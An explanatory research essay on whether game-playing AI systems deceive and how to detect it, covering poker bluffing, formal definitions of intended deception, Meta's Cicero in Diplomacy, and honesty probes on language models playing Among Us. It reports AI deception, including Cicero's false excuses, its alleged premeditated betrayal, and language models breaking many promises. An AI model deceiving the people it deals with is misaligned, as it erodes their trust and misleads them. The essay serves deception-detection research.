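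The level-0 part of GameNet can make this calculation in three layers. The first finds Ben's highest payoff in each column. The second puts ones in the column where that payoff is larger and zeros in the other. The third erases Anna's payoffs in the column of zeros, which leaves 3 for up and 5 for down. The network then turns these into probabilities proportional to e³ and e⁵, so it predicts that Anna will play down 88% of the time. Although this part of the network is labelled as having no strategy, its output is a level-1 response to a prediction about Ben.

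The proof shows what GameNet could do, but not that the trained network did it. To find out whether strategic reasoning was needed, d'Eon and colleagues built ElementaryNet, whose level-0 part can't perform this calculation. ElementaryNet combines the two players' payoffs for each outcome into one number, θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂, before passing the game to that part. Anna needs Ben's payoffs to predict his action and her own to choose a response, and a single number per outcome doesn't preserve both. The level-0 part can average the results of several calculations, but each uses only one set of combined numbers. The researchers prove that the level-0 part therefore can't represent a response to any opponent who reliably favours an action that is much better whatever the other player does.

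Both networks were tested on 26,553 choices that people made in 366 games. With strategic layers added, ElementaryNet predicted the choices about as well as GameNet. Without them, it did worse than a basic model that combines strategic reasoning with random level-0 play. This is good evidence that the strategic layers captured reasoning that the restricted part could not, and that GameNet's success without them had been misleading. Even so, the fitted versions of ElementaryNet assigned more than 70% of players to level 0, which means they treated most players as not predicting their opponent.

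Researchers could use the same approach to look for opponent models in poker networks. They could train one network that sees earlier hands against the same opponent and another that doesn't, then have both play opponents with very different habits. If the two networks win equally often, the researchers would have no reason to think the first has an opponent model. If the first wins more, they could give it the history of a different opponent and check whether its predictions and bets change to suit that player.

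## When does a bluff show an intention to deceive?

A player can use a good model of the opponent to choose when to bluff, but can also bluff without one. We can't tell from the log of a hand whether Ben bet the jack to fool Anna or out of habit.

Smith and colleagues separate such cases with a scale based on research into animals. Passive deception involves no decision, as when a stick insect's body fools predators. Conditioned deception responds to the situation, but instinct or habit explains it. For example, an opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a language model can learn in training to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. In tactical deception, the deceiver acts to change someone else's mental state. Their example is a poker player who bluffs to make an opponent overestimate the player's hand, and who would act differently if they had other beliefs about that opponent.

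It is hard to tell habit from tactics by watching a single act. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden when let out. It may have planned to fool its owner or just learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting only from habit.

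Habitual and tactical bluffs may have little in common inside a network, so a detector that recognises every tactical bluff could miss every habitual one. A researcher who had labelled both kinds as deceptive would then wrongly conclude that the detector was bad.

### A bluff that gains nothing

Suppose Ben has the jack in Kuhn poker. Anna is equally likely to have the queen or the king. At equilibrium, she folds two thirds of her queens and none of her kings, so Ben's bet wins 1 chip a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise:

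(1/3)(+1) + (2/3)(−2) = −1

If he checks instead, he loses 1 chip, either because her card is higher or because he folds to her bet. The bluff therefore gains him nothing on this hand. More generally, if Anna folds the queen with probability f, betting the jack earns an average of 1.5f − 2 chips, which beats checking only when f is above 2/3.

| How Anna plays the queen against a bet | Betting the jack | Checking the jack | Better choice |
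|---|---|---|---|
| Folds two times in three (equilibrium) | −1 | −1 | Neither |
| Always folds | −0.5 | −1 | Bet |
| Never folds | −2 | −1 | Check |

Counterfactual regret minimisation reaches the equilibrium rate of bluffing without modelling Anna's mind. The finished strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation, and none of them represents what Anna believes.

The bluffs do affect how much Anna can learn from a bet. If Ben bet only kings and Anna worked this out, she would fold every queen, and each king he bet would win 1 chip. If he also bets a third of his jacks and she plays her equilibrium strategy, she calls with a third of her queens, and his kings win an average of 7/6 chips. The benefit of bluffing with the jack therefore comes in the hands where he has the king.

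### When an outcome counts as intended

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers also count accidental cases, but many don't. A bet can qualify, since the definition doesn't require a statement. But the attempt has to succeed, so if Anna calls, Ben has at most tried to deceive her.

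Even if she folds, it isn't obvious that she has a false belief. With the queen in her hand, she gives a probability of 1/4 to Ben having the jack. That is the correct probability, even though his bet moved her away from the truth this time.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a formal version of the definition from earlier work by Ward and others. One player deceives another about a claim if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second falsely believes the claim, and the first doesn't believe it. Here, a player believes a claim if she acts as though she had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had she observed it to be false. By this standard, when Anna has the queen, she believes that Ben has the king whenever she happens to fold and the jack whenever she happens to call, even though she gives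 the jack a probability of 1/4 in both cases.

Sahbane and colleagues give the example of a war game in which one side is strong 90% of the time and chooses to defend or retreat. Its enemy sees the choice and decides whether to attack. The first side earns 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its strength, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. At equilibrium, the first side always defends, and the enemy attacks only after a retreat. A weak side therefore earns 2 points by defending, compared with 1 by retreating. It would earn 3 by retreating if the enemy were certain not to attack, so it defends to prevent an attack. Sahbane and colleagues conclude that the weak side deceives its enemy. Because the first side defends whether it is strong or weak, the enemy's estimate of the chance that it is strong stays at 90%. The deception consists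 of withholding information that an honest strategy would have revealed.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a fuller account of intention. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance also destroys a neighbour's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends the payment. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would start the fire anyway, so he doesn't intend that. In symbols, an agent following strategy π intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some alternative strategy π̂,

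E[payoff from π] ≤ E[payoff from π̂ with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of fixed outcomes would satisfy the inequality. The fixing can apply in some situations and not others, such as only when Anna has the queen.

At equilibrium, betting and checking the jack both earn −1 on average. Checking is therefore as good as betting without guaranteeing any outcome, which satisfies the inequality, so Ben does not intend Anna's fold. If Anna always folds the queen, betting earns −0.5 on average and checking earns −1. But if she were guaranteed to give up the pot with the queen even when he checks, checking would earn ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0. This is better than betting, so her fold was his reason for betting, and he does intend it.

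A tiny difference in payoffs can change the label. If Anna folds 67% of her queens instead of two thirds, bluffing earns Ben an extra 0.005 chips and her fold counts as intended. A trained network would rarely be exactly indifferent, so the label could depend on small errors in training. It also depends on how often Ben thinks Anna folds. The researcher would need to know that belief before labeling his intention, but it is one of the things the interpretability tool is supposed to find.

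The answer also depends on which alternative the bluff is compared with. Checking the jack and then calling a bet loses an average of 1.5 chips. The equilibrium bluff does better than that, so under this comparison at least some of Anna's folds would count as intended.

A player can also intend a fold without intending a false belief. Even if Anna were certain to think that Ben had the king, he would still have to bet, because she can't fold until he does and her queen would win if he checked. Guaranteeing the belief doesn't make checking as good as betting, so on this definition he intends the fold but not the belief. Sahbane and colleagues' conditions can still count this as deception because they require an intention only about the decision, while the traditional definition requires one about the belief.

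### Changing the opponent

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version that doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs or goals. The researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then behaves differently. They apply this to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When other researchers put the coin in front of one agent, it still ran to the end, so it had not been going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

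They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always plays optimally and prefers a strategy to an alternative only when it earns strictly more. An equilibrium bluffer breaks the second condition, because he bets the jack even though betting earns him no more than checking. If we guaranteed him the pot whenever Anna had the queen, he would do better by checking every jack. The behavioural version therefore counts the fold as intended, but the version based on payoffs does not.

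In poker, changing the opponent is easier than guaranteeing an outcome. A player who bluffs because he expects Anna to fold should always bet with a jack if she always folds the queen, and never bet with it if she never folds the queen.

A change in bluffing still doesn't show that the player represents Anna's beliefs. The player could be following a crude rule based on her past folds and calls. Even a player who predicts her folds accurately may model only her actions, since the bluff works equally well whatever her reason for folding.

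A more informative test keeps Anna's record the same but changes what she can be fooled about. Suppose she has folded every queen so far, and Ben now learns that she can see his card. If he relies on her record, he will keep bluffing. If he represents how the bluff works, he should stop, because she will call when she sees the jack. A network could also have learned to stop as a reflex, if it had trained against opponents who could see its cards. The evidence is stronger if the cue that the opponent can see the card never appeared in training, and stronger still if the player responds correctly to several unrelated cues. Even then, a large enough collection of reflexes could produce the same behaviour.

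Failing the test doesn't rule out an intention to deceive either. A professional might use a random number to decide when to bluff because she doesn't trust her guesses about opponents. She would then bluff at the same rate against everyone while still intending to mislead them. A network might also represent Anna's beliefs but fail to use that representation, as may have happened with the language models in the matrix games.

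Editing a language model's prompt to change the opponent can also affect the model in other ways. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, the model refused. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. The researchers suggest instead that naming the explosive may have changed what the model took the text to be, or how much weight it gave to avoiding harm. Similarly, a model told that its opponent can see its cards might play cautiously because it suspects a trick.

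### How deeply a deceiver must reason

In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) argue that deception requires theory of mind. They rank players by the depth of their theory of mind. A level −1 player reacts without modelling anyone. A level 0 player models others as level −1, and a level 1 player models others as level 0, including their beliefs.

Their definition has four conditions. The deceptive strategy must earn at least as much as any other strategy. The victim must consider a false description of the deceiver at least as likely as the true one. This must lead her to a worse action than she would have chosen with deeper reasoning. The deceiver must reason more deeply than she does, so that she can't work out what is happening.

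Ben's equilibrium bluff meets the first two conditions, since it earns as much as checking and leaves Anna thinking he is three times as likely to hold the king as the jack. It fails the other two, because deeper reasoning would give her the same probabilities and no better action, and Ben doesn't need to reason more deeply than she does. Alon and colleagues call poker a canonical example of deception in a zero-sum game, but their definition seems to exclude poker at equilibrium.

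Their own zero-sum game has a different kind of bluff. The row player knows which of two payoff tables is in use, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's choices over 12 rounds. Each number in the tables is the amount the row player wins and the column player loses.

| Table and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
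| Table 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A level −1 row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it usually plays top in table 1 and bottom in table 2. A level 0 column player can therefore infer the table and choose the column where it loses nothing. But a level 1 row player with table 1 starts by playing bottom. The column player concludes that they are in table 2, chooses left and loses 4. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points. This bluff profits from the false belief it creates, unlike Ben's equilibrium bluff.

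The changed-opponent test also works in another of their games, where the right answer is known. A sender repeatedly offers to share some money, and if the receiver rejects an offer, neither gets anything. A level 1 sender begins with a high offer, so that a level 0 receiver mistakes it for a sender who makes offers at random, and then offers much less. The receiver accepts, because rejecting offers can't influence a random sender. The researchers then gave the receiver an alarm that went off when the offers or its total reward didn't fit any sender it could model. The deceptive senders, which could predict the alarm, varied their offers more, and in one setting the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. These senders are designed to calculate the receiver's beliefs, so the change in behaviour correctly points to tactical deception.

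The same simulations also show how the test can give the wrong result. A level 1 row player would fail it, even though it models other players' beliefs. Against a level 2 column player, who sees through the bluff, it keeps bluffing and loses, because it can't represent such an opponent and attributes its opponent's unexpected choices to randomness. A level 0 receiver would pass, although its model of the sender contains no beliefs. It rejects low offers from a sender who might raise them and accepts any offer from one who makes offers at random. Alon and colleagues call this deception too, with "false-beliefs" in quotation marks, but the level −1 sender has no model of the receiver that could be false.

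Their conclusion that deception requires theory of mind follows largely from the fourth condition, which is itself about depth of reasoning. A program that had memorised the level 1 row player's moves would fool the level 0 column player just as well.

### Deception by function

The best argument for calling equilibrium bluffs deceptive is based on their function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 2004 definition, by a different Smith, under which lying is any behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Because the network also bets with jacks, Anna can't conclude from a bet that it holds a king. On this view, the bet can be deceptive even if the network doesn't represent that effect, just as an opossum can deceive by playing dead without knowing why it does so.

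The opposing view is that a bluff is only part of a mixed strategy unless the model represents how the bluff will affect its opponent's beliefs. Players of rock-paper-scissors also randomise to avoid being predictable, and nobody considers that lying. This view fits the worry about AI systems better, because a system that misleads people by reflex should be easier to catch and retrain than one that adapts to whoever is checking it.

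ReBeL, the poker program that works with shared beliefs, falls between the two views. It represents how each bet changes what an onlooker should believe, and uses this to value the bet. But it assumes that the onlooker knows its strategy, so the onlooker's belief is always correct on average. ReBeL therefore represents how to keep Anna uncertain, but not how to give her a false belief about its strategy.

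Requiring a representation creates a problem for probes, because a player could behave tactically without a representation that a probe can find. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour, even if the belief has no identifiable place inside the system. They compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each attack through a separate search, with no common feature that marks it as a discovered attack. Similarly, a poker program that uses search might have no "deception" feature even if it bluffs only opponents who can be fooled.

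A researcher who trains a probe has to choose between these views when she labels the hands. If every bet with a jack counts as deceptive, the probe can score perfectly by detecting a jack and a bet. If only tactical bluffs count, she needs hands with the same card and bet but different reasons for betting, and she can't find those reasons in the record of a single hand.

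## What does the Diplomacy program Cicero show about plans, promises and lies?

Unlike a bet in poker, a message in Diplomacy can come with a plan. Meta's program Cicero chooses its orders first and then writes messages to match them. Researchers can therefore compare what it told another player with what it was planning at the time.

Seven players compete in Diplomacy, each controlling a European power such as France or Turkey. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Every turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then write secret orders. The rules don't oblige them to keep their promises. A unit can move, hold its position or support another unit, including another player's. Equal forces block each other, so players rarely get far without help.

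Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 online games in 2022. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's score averaged 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

### From a forecast to a message

Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message. It starts with a network trained on human games, which uses the board and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely each player is to give each set of orders. This estimate, called the anchor policy, isn't reliable enough alone, because a network that only imitates people can learn false connections between what players write and what they do.

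Cicero corrects the forecast with an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player i wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do in that situation:

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's strategy, π₋ᵢ is everyone else's, uᵢ is the player's expected score and τᵢ is the anchor policy. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between πᵢ and τᵢ, which is zero when they match and grows as they become more different. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human play. If the other players' strategies are fixed, the player's best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected score.

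Suppose England promises Cicero a truce. The anchor policy gives a 10% chance that England will attack anyway, and attacking would raise England's expected score by two percentage points. With λ at 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack is 11%. With λ at 0.01, it is 45%, and at 0.001 an attack is almost certain. Cicero uses a range of values for λ, so its forecast allows for both players who follow habit and players who pursue any gain, however small.

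This gives Cicero an opponent model without a lie detector. It never estimates whether a message is honest, only what the sender will do.

Cicero then chooses its own orders a by maximising u(a) + 0.003 ln τ(a). The second term weakly favours orders that fit what Cicero has told other players. If the anchor policy τ makes keeping a promise ten times as likely as breaking it, keeping the promise gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score. Cicero will break the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than that.

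The plan behind a message also includes orders for the recipient. Cicero picks the orders that would help it most from those the recipient might plausibly give. Bakhtin and colleagues call the two sets of orders, Cicero's and the recipient's, an "intent". The word refers to moves on the board and doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages based on this plan, the board and the conversations so far. Sixteen classifiers then screen the candidates for nonsense. Another filter uses a network that predicts orders from dialogue, and rejects messages that lower the probability the network assigns to Cicero's planned orders. On a small test set, that filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.

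A third filter estimates how much each message would harm Cicero's position, because honest messages can give away an attack. Cicero predicts how the recipient would act after reading each of eight candidate messages, then calculates how well its planned orders would do against that response. If the candidates differ enough in value, it discards the worst three and chooses at random from the rest. In 62% of comparisons, Diplomacy experts preferred the message that passed the filter to the one that failed.

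### How the training messages got their labels

To train the language model to follow a plan, the developers needed to know the plan behind each message in their training data, which came from 40,408 human games. The data didn't include those plans, and the orders players later gave were a poor substitute because a player might have lied in the message or changed their mind after writing it.

The developers dealt with lies by training a separate network to predict orders from dialogue, using a "truthful" subset of the games. To select this subset, they estimated how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns with the highest estimates. This method would miss lies that the victim never noticed.

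To deal with players changing their minds, they cut off each conversation at the message they wanted to label, then added invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. They used the orders the network then predicted as the label. On a small hand-labelled test set, the labels matched the orders described in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

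The label therefore describes what the sender would do if the message were sincere. If a player wrote "I'll support you into Belgium" and then attacked Belgium, the label would normally be the support. Only the labelling network trained on the truthful subset. The language model that writes Cicero's messages also trained on the lies, but their labels made them look honest, so it had little opportunity to learn how people write when they are hiding a plan.

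### What the log can settle

Suppose Cicero promises to support England. The plan behind the message and the final orders give four possibilities.

| Plan when Cicero sent the promise | Final orders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Support England | Support England | Cicero kept its promise |
| Support England | Attack England | The promise matched the plan, which then changed |
| Attack England | Attack England | The promise was false when sent |
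| Attack England | Support England | The promise was false when sent, but the plan changed |

Without the plan, an observer could not distinguish the second case from the third. Even with the plan, an observer can't tell whether a false promise was a lie or a writing error, because no variable in Cicero records a decision to deceive. Experts judged that 93% of the language model's unfiltered messages fitted the plan, so the model sometimes contradicts the plan by mistake.

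A researcher could investigate further by editing the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues show that, with the same board, three different plans for England produce different messages to France, Germany and Russia. If Cicero promised England support whether the plan was to support England or attack it, the promise would not depend on the plan. If Cicero promised support more often when the plan was to attack, that would be much better evidence of deception.

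The log is less useful for promises about later turns. Cicero plans only its current orders, and a network that imitates people fills in the next set, so Cicero may promise to help next spring without having decided whether it will. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero does not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

The value filter is the closest thing in Cicero to a motive for misleading someone. It compares messages by their effect on the recipient's behaviour, assuming the recipient doesn't know Cicero's plan. If Cicero is about to attack, a message that keeps the victim's armies elsewhere gets a high value. But the filter can only choose among messages that mostly fit the plan, so it is more likely to produce omissions than false promises.

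Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who worked on Cicero, reports in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero often stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them. He says every candidate message was honest about the attack, so the value filter rejected them all. But in the published design, that filter removes only three of eight candidates, so other filters may have contributed.

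After such a silence, Cicero often apologised for not seeing the other player's message in time and claimed that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often forgave it. The excuse was false, since Cicero had received the message and chosen a different plan. Zijlstra thinks it used the excuse because people in the training games often wrote something similar after a silence. If so, the excuse had the effect of a lie, but Cicero may have produced it without calculating that players would believe it.

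### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit Q&A, Meta's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind about what it has discussed but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call Cicero "an expert liar". Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it made the plan with Germany before the promise to England.

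The order of the messages is good evidence against a single change of plan, but Cicero could still have been inconsistent. It recalculated its plan after every message, so it could have abandoned the invasion while talking to England and returned to it later. A separate machine handled the conversation with each player and did not start again when a third player wrote, so its messages could be slightly out of date. Knowing the plan behind the promise to England would help settle the matter, because if that plan included the invasion, the promise was false when Cicero sent it.

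The disagreement is partly about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals. By that standard, Cicero can be deceptive even if it never plans to mislead anyone. But calling the deception "premeditated" implies that Cicero planned it, and showing that takes more evidence than the transcript.

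Their other examples also differ in kind. As Austria, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to, which could have been a change of plan. In another game, after a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, it falsely told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The planned orders contain nothing about phone calls, so they can't show whether Cicero represented the statement as false. The developers had tried to block invented details about personal life, which the language model had picked up from human conversations.

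Even without messages, planning can produce behaviour that looks deceptive. Zijlstra played Austria against Diplodocus, another Meta program, in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of his supply centres, then repeatedly supported his units when this had no tactical purpose. He took the support as an offer of friendship and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus attacked immediately. It may have planned the attack from the start, or it may have been cooperating until an opportunity appeared.

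### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero misleads people, which individual examples can't show. The study used 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The players knew they were facing a program. Cicero won 20 of the games.

Wongkamjan and colleagues adapted a method from Denis Peskov and colleagues, who in 2020 asked Diplomacy players to mark their own lies as they sent them. Peskov's team told players that lying typically means saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. In the team's 12 games, players marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5%. Wongkamjan's team used a looser definition, which included hedging and anything else the sender considered deceptive. They also asked players to mark suspected lies in the messages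 they received.

Cicero can't label its own lies in this way, so the researchers also built an automatic detector of broken commitments. The detector translates each message into a formal description of the promised moves and reports a broken commitment if a promised move is missing from the sender's final orders.

| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans | Humans to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 2,276 | 5,151 |
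| Detector found a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Recipient suspected a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% | Not available |
| Sender admitted a lie | Not available | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Cicero broke commitments to humans about half as often per message as humans did to one another, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often.

The detector's precision was only 0.51, so about half of the broken commitments it reported were false alarms. It also missed 29% of the real ones. These errors matter less if they affect Cicero and humans equally, but the detector may be more accurate on one kind of writing than the other.

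The comparison also depends on the denominator. Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per player as the humans did. When messages between copies of Cicero are included, the detector found an average of 1.3 broken commitments per game for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each human, so by this measure Cicero was hardly more reliable than the humans.

Suspicion is an even worse guide to honesty. Humans suspected 162 of one another's messages, and only five of those were lies the sender had admitted. Random guessing would have found about three. Players could also identify the program fairly well by the end of a game and may have trusted it less for that reason. Contradictory messages could also have lowered their trust.

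Broken commitments don't rise with admitted lies either. Humans admitted lying to Cicero more than twice as often as to one another, but the detector found slightly fewer broken commitments to Cicero. Many lies include no promise of a specific move, and players break many promises because their plans change.

Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's planned actions, but they used them to measure persuasion, by checking whether another player's suggestion changed the plan. Their test for broken commitments compares messages only with final orders, so it can't distinguish a promise that was false when sent from one that Cicero later abandoned. Comparing each promise with Cicero's plan when it sent the promise would bear most directly on the dispute.

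Cicero's victories don't show that it deceives people well. In 180 further games, copies of Cicero that could talk played against copies that could not. The best form of communication gained an average of 0.2 supply centres over random messages, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

### Offers that are too good to be true

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Cicero to look for lies by human players. Cicero includes a network that estimates each player's expected score from a position. The researchers used this network to calculate whether an offer would appeal to the recipient, whether believing it would hurt the recipient, and whether the proposer would gain.

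Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises not to attack it. Italy can accept or follow its own plan, and Austria can keep its promise or attack. In the formulas below, I is Italy's expected score and A is Austria's. The percentages are invented.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bait: what Italy hopes to gain | I(accept, promise kept) − I(own plan, promise kept) | 20% − 17% = 3 points |
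| Switch: what Italy loses if Austria attacks | I(accept, promise kept) − I(accept, attack) | 20% − 11% = 9 points |
| Edge: what Austria gains from being believed | A(accept, attack) − A(own plan, attack) | 18% − 14% = 4 points |

A classifier then combines these three numbers with the text of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, including 80 admitted lies. It caught 19 of the lies with one false alarm, for a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238. Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, found more than half of the lies when asked directly, but fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies.

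Most of the lies the classifier missed contained no proposal that the software could extract. In a larger collection of games, where people checked the flagged messages against the senders' final orders, precision fell to 0.727. The comparison didn't include the same text classifier without the three measures, so the results don't show how much the measures contributed.

The method also finds offers that would be advantageous to break, not offers that someone intends to break. In the one false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. The three measures are therefore a useful control for a deception probe. If the probe can't outperform them, it may only have learned to recognise situations in which deception is advantageous.

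### Language models at the same table

General language models can now play Diplomacy without Cicero's planner, so they don't produce the same record of planned orders. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal single-player version. Later that year, *Democratizing Diplomacy*, by Duffy, Paech and colleagues, introduced a text description of the board that let even models with 24 billion parameters complete full games.

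Duffy and colleagues measured how often four models broke their promises when each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises, and another judged whether the next orders fulfilled them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

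The researchers call these broken promises betrayals, but some may have been mistakes. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that promises of support are harder to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, while a support order has to name the right units and places, and the models often got these orders wrong. The judges were also imperfect. Three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings agreed only moderately when they checked 50 messages (a kappa of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

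The software keeps a private strategic diary for each model. Researchers could compare a model's promises with its diary, as they could compare Cicero's promises with its plans. But the model writes the diary itself, and the entries may not describe what determines its orders. Cicero's plans directly determine its orders, because it plays the most recent plan when the turn ends.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, sorted messages into eight tactics, including apologies, reassurance and reasoning. They found that language models negotiate differently from people, and that further training on human games reduces the difference. Their categories don't record sincerity, so Cicero's false excuse and a genuine apology would get the same label.

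*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses Welfare Diplomacy, a variant in which players earn points each year for having more supply centres than military units. Several players can do well at once, so there should be less reason to betray an ally. A researcher could have the same model play this variant and standard Diplomacy, and check whether it makes fewer false promises when it has less to gain from them. But the players in this study didn't reveal specific orders in their messages, so there would be few promises to check.

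### Where a probe could look

Bakhtin and colleagues report no probing of Cicero's activations. The 2024 and 2025 studies by Wongkamjan and colleagues rely on Cicero's messages, logged plans and estimated scores. Meta has released the program, so researchers could probe its activations.

Probing the language model for Cicero's plan would show little, because the plan is part of its input, as the range is for the poker program ReBeL. Researchers would learn more by looking for a sign in the activations that the message contradicts the plan. If the activations reliably differed between false and true promises while the model was writing them, the false promises would look less like mistakes. The researchers would still need to rule out that the probe, rather than the model, had compared the message with the plan.

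The network that predicts orders from dialogue allows a different test, of how it represents other people's deception rather than its own. It processes other players' messages without labels showing which are honest, but in Peskov's games the senders labeled their messages as honest or deceptive. A probe could test whether the network represents a message as a lie or only predicts the sender's moves.

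An intention to deceive would be harder to find, because Cicero divides the relevant information among several networks. The language model receives the conversations and the plan but not the expected scores, which come from a network that doesn't receive the conversations. Ordinary code combines their outputs when it chooses orders and filters messages. Cicero could therefore select a misleading message because of its effect on the victim without any one network representing that reason. To find the reason, a researcher would have to rerun the value filter on the message and on an honest alternative, and check whether the victim's predicted response explains any difference in the results.

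## Can probes pick out the deceiver in Among Us, Werewolf and Secret Hitler?

In social deduction games, players with hidden roles openly discuss who is on which side. Unlike Cicero, a general language model can play these games without help from other networks. The same model reads its secret role, makes a plan and writes messages to the other players, so if it represents a reason for misleading them, researchers have only one network to search.

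Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) carried out such a search in a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Seven language-model players are on a spaceship, five of them crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates move between rooms completing tasks, while impostors can fake tasks, kill crewmates and travel through vents that only they can use. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players hold three rounds of discussion and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or getting rid of both impostors, and the impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until the game ends after 50 steps.

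On each turn, a player receives the rules, its role, its recent observations and a list of allowed actions. It writes a summary of what it remembers, then a plan, then an action, which may be a speech. The software saves all three and tracks every player's location, so a researcher can check an alibi against where the speaker was.

The prompt tells impostors their role, who their partner is, and that they must craft their speech carefully because everyone will vote, but it doesn't tell them to lie.

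### Probes trained outside the game

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso probed Microsoft's Phi-4 using 400 games between it and Llama 3.3 70B. Their probes were logistic regressions on the activations after layer 20 of 40, at the last ten tokens (words or word pieces) of each text.

They trained separate probes on four datasets. TruthfulQA pairs factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. DishonestQA uses the same questions and answers but adds an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. RepEng, from earlier research on honesty, contains a similar contrast. The fourth came from the games.

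The probe trained on RepEng had an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception in Among Us, although its training data included nothing from the game. It therefore can't have learned from labelled examples that the word "Impostor" signals deception. It learned a direction that separates instructed honesty from instructed dishonesty, and the same direction also separates honest from deceptive turns in the game.

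When the researchers trained probes on smaller parts of the same dataset, the probes pointed in different directions but scored about equally well. Many directions can separate the two classes, so a high score doesn't show which property a direction represents.

### What the labels measure

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each turn from 1 to 10 for lying and deception, based on the player's role, memory, reasoning and action. The researchers then converted these scores to yes-or-no labels.

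The judge's instructions define lying only by factual correctness, so a mistake counts as a lie. In a sample turn from the paper, an impostor has just travelled through a vent from Medbay to Electrical, but its saved memory still lists its location as Medbay. If it later told a meeting that it had been in Medbay at that moment, the judge could mark the statement as a lie even though the player believed it.

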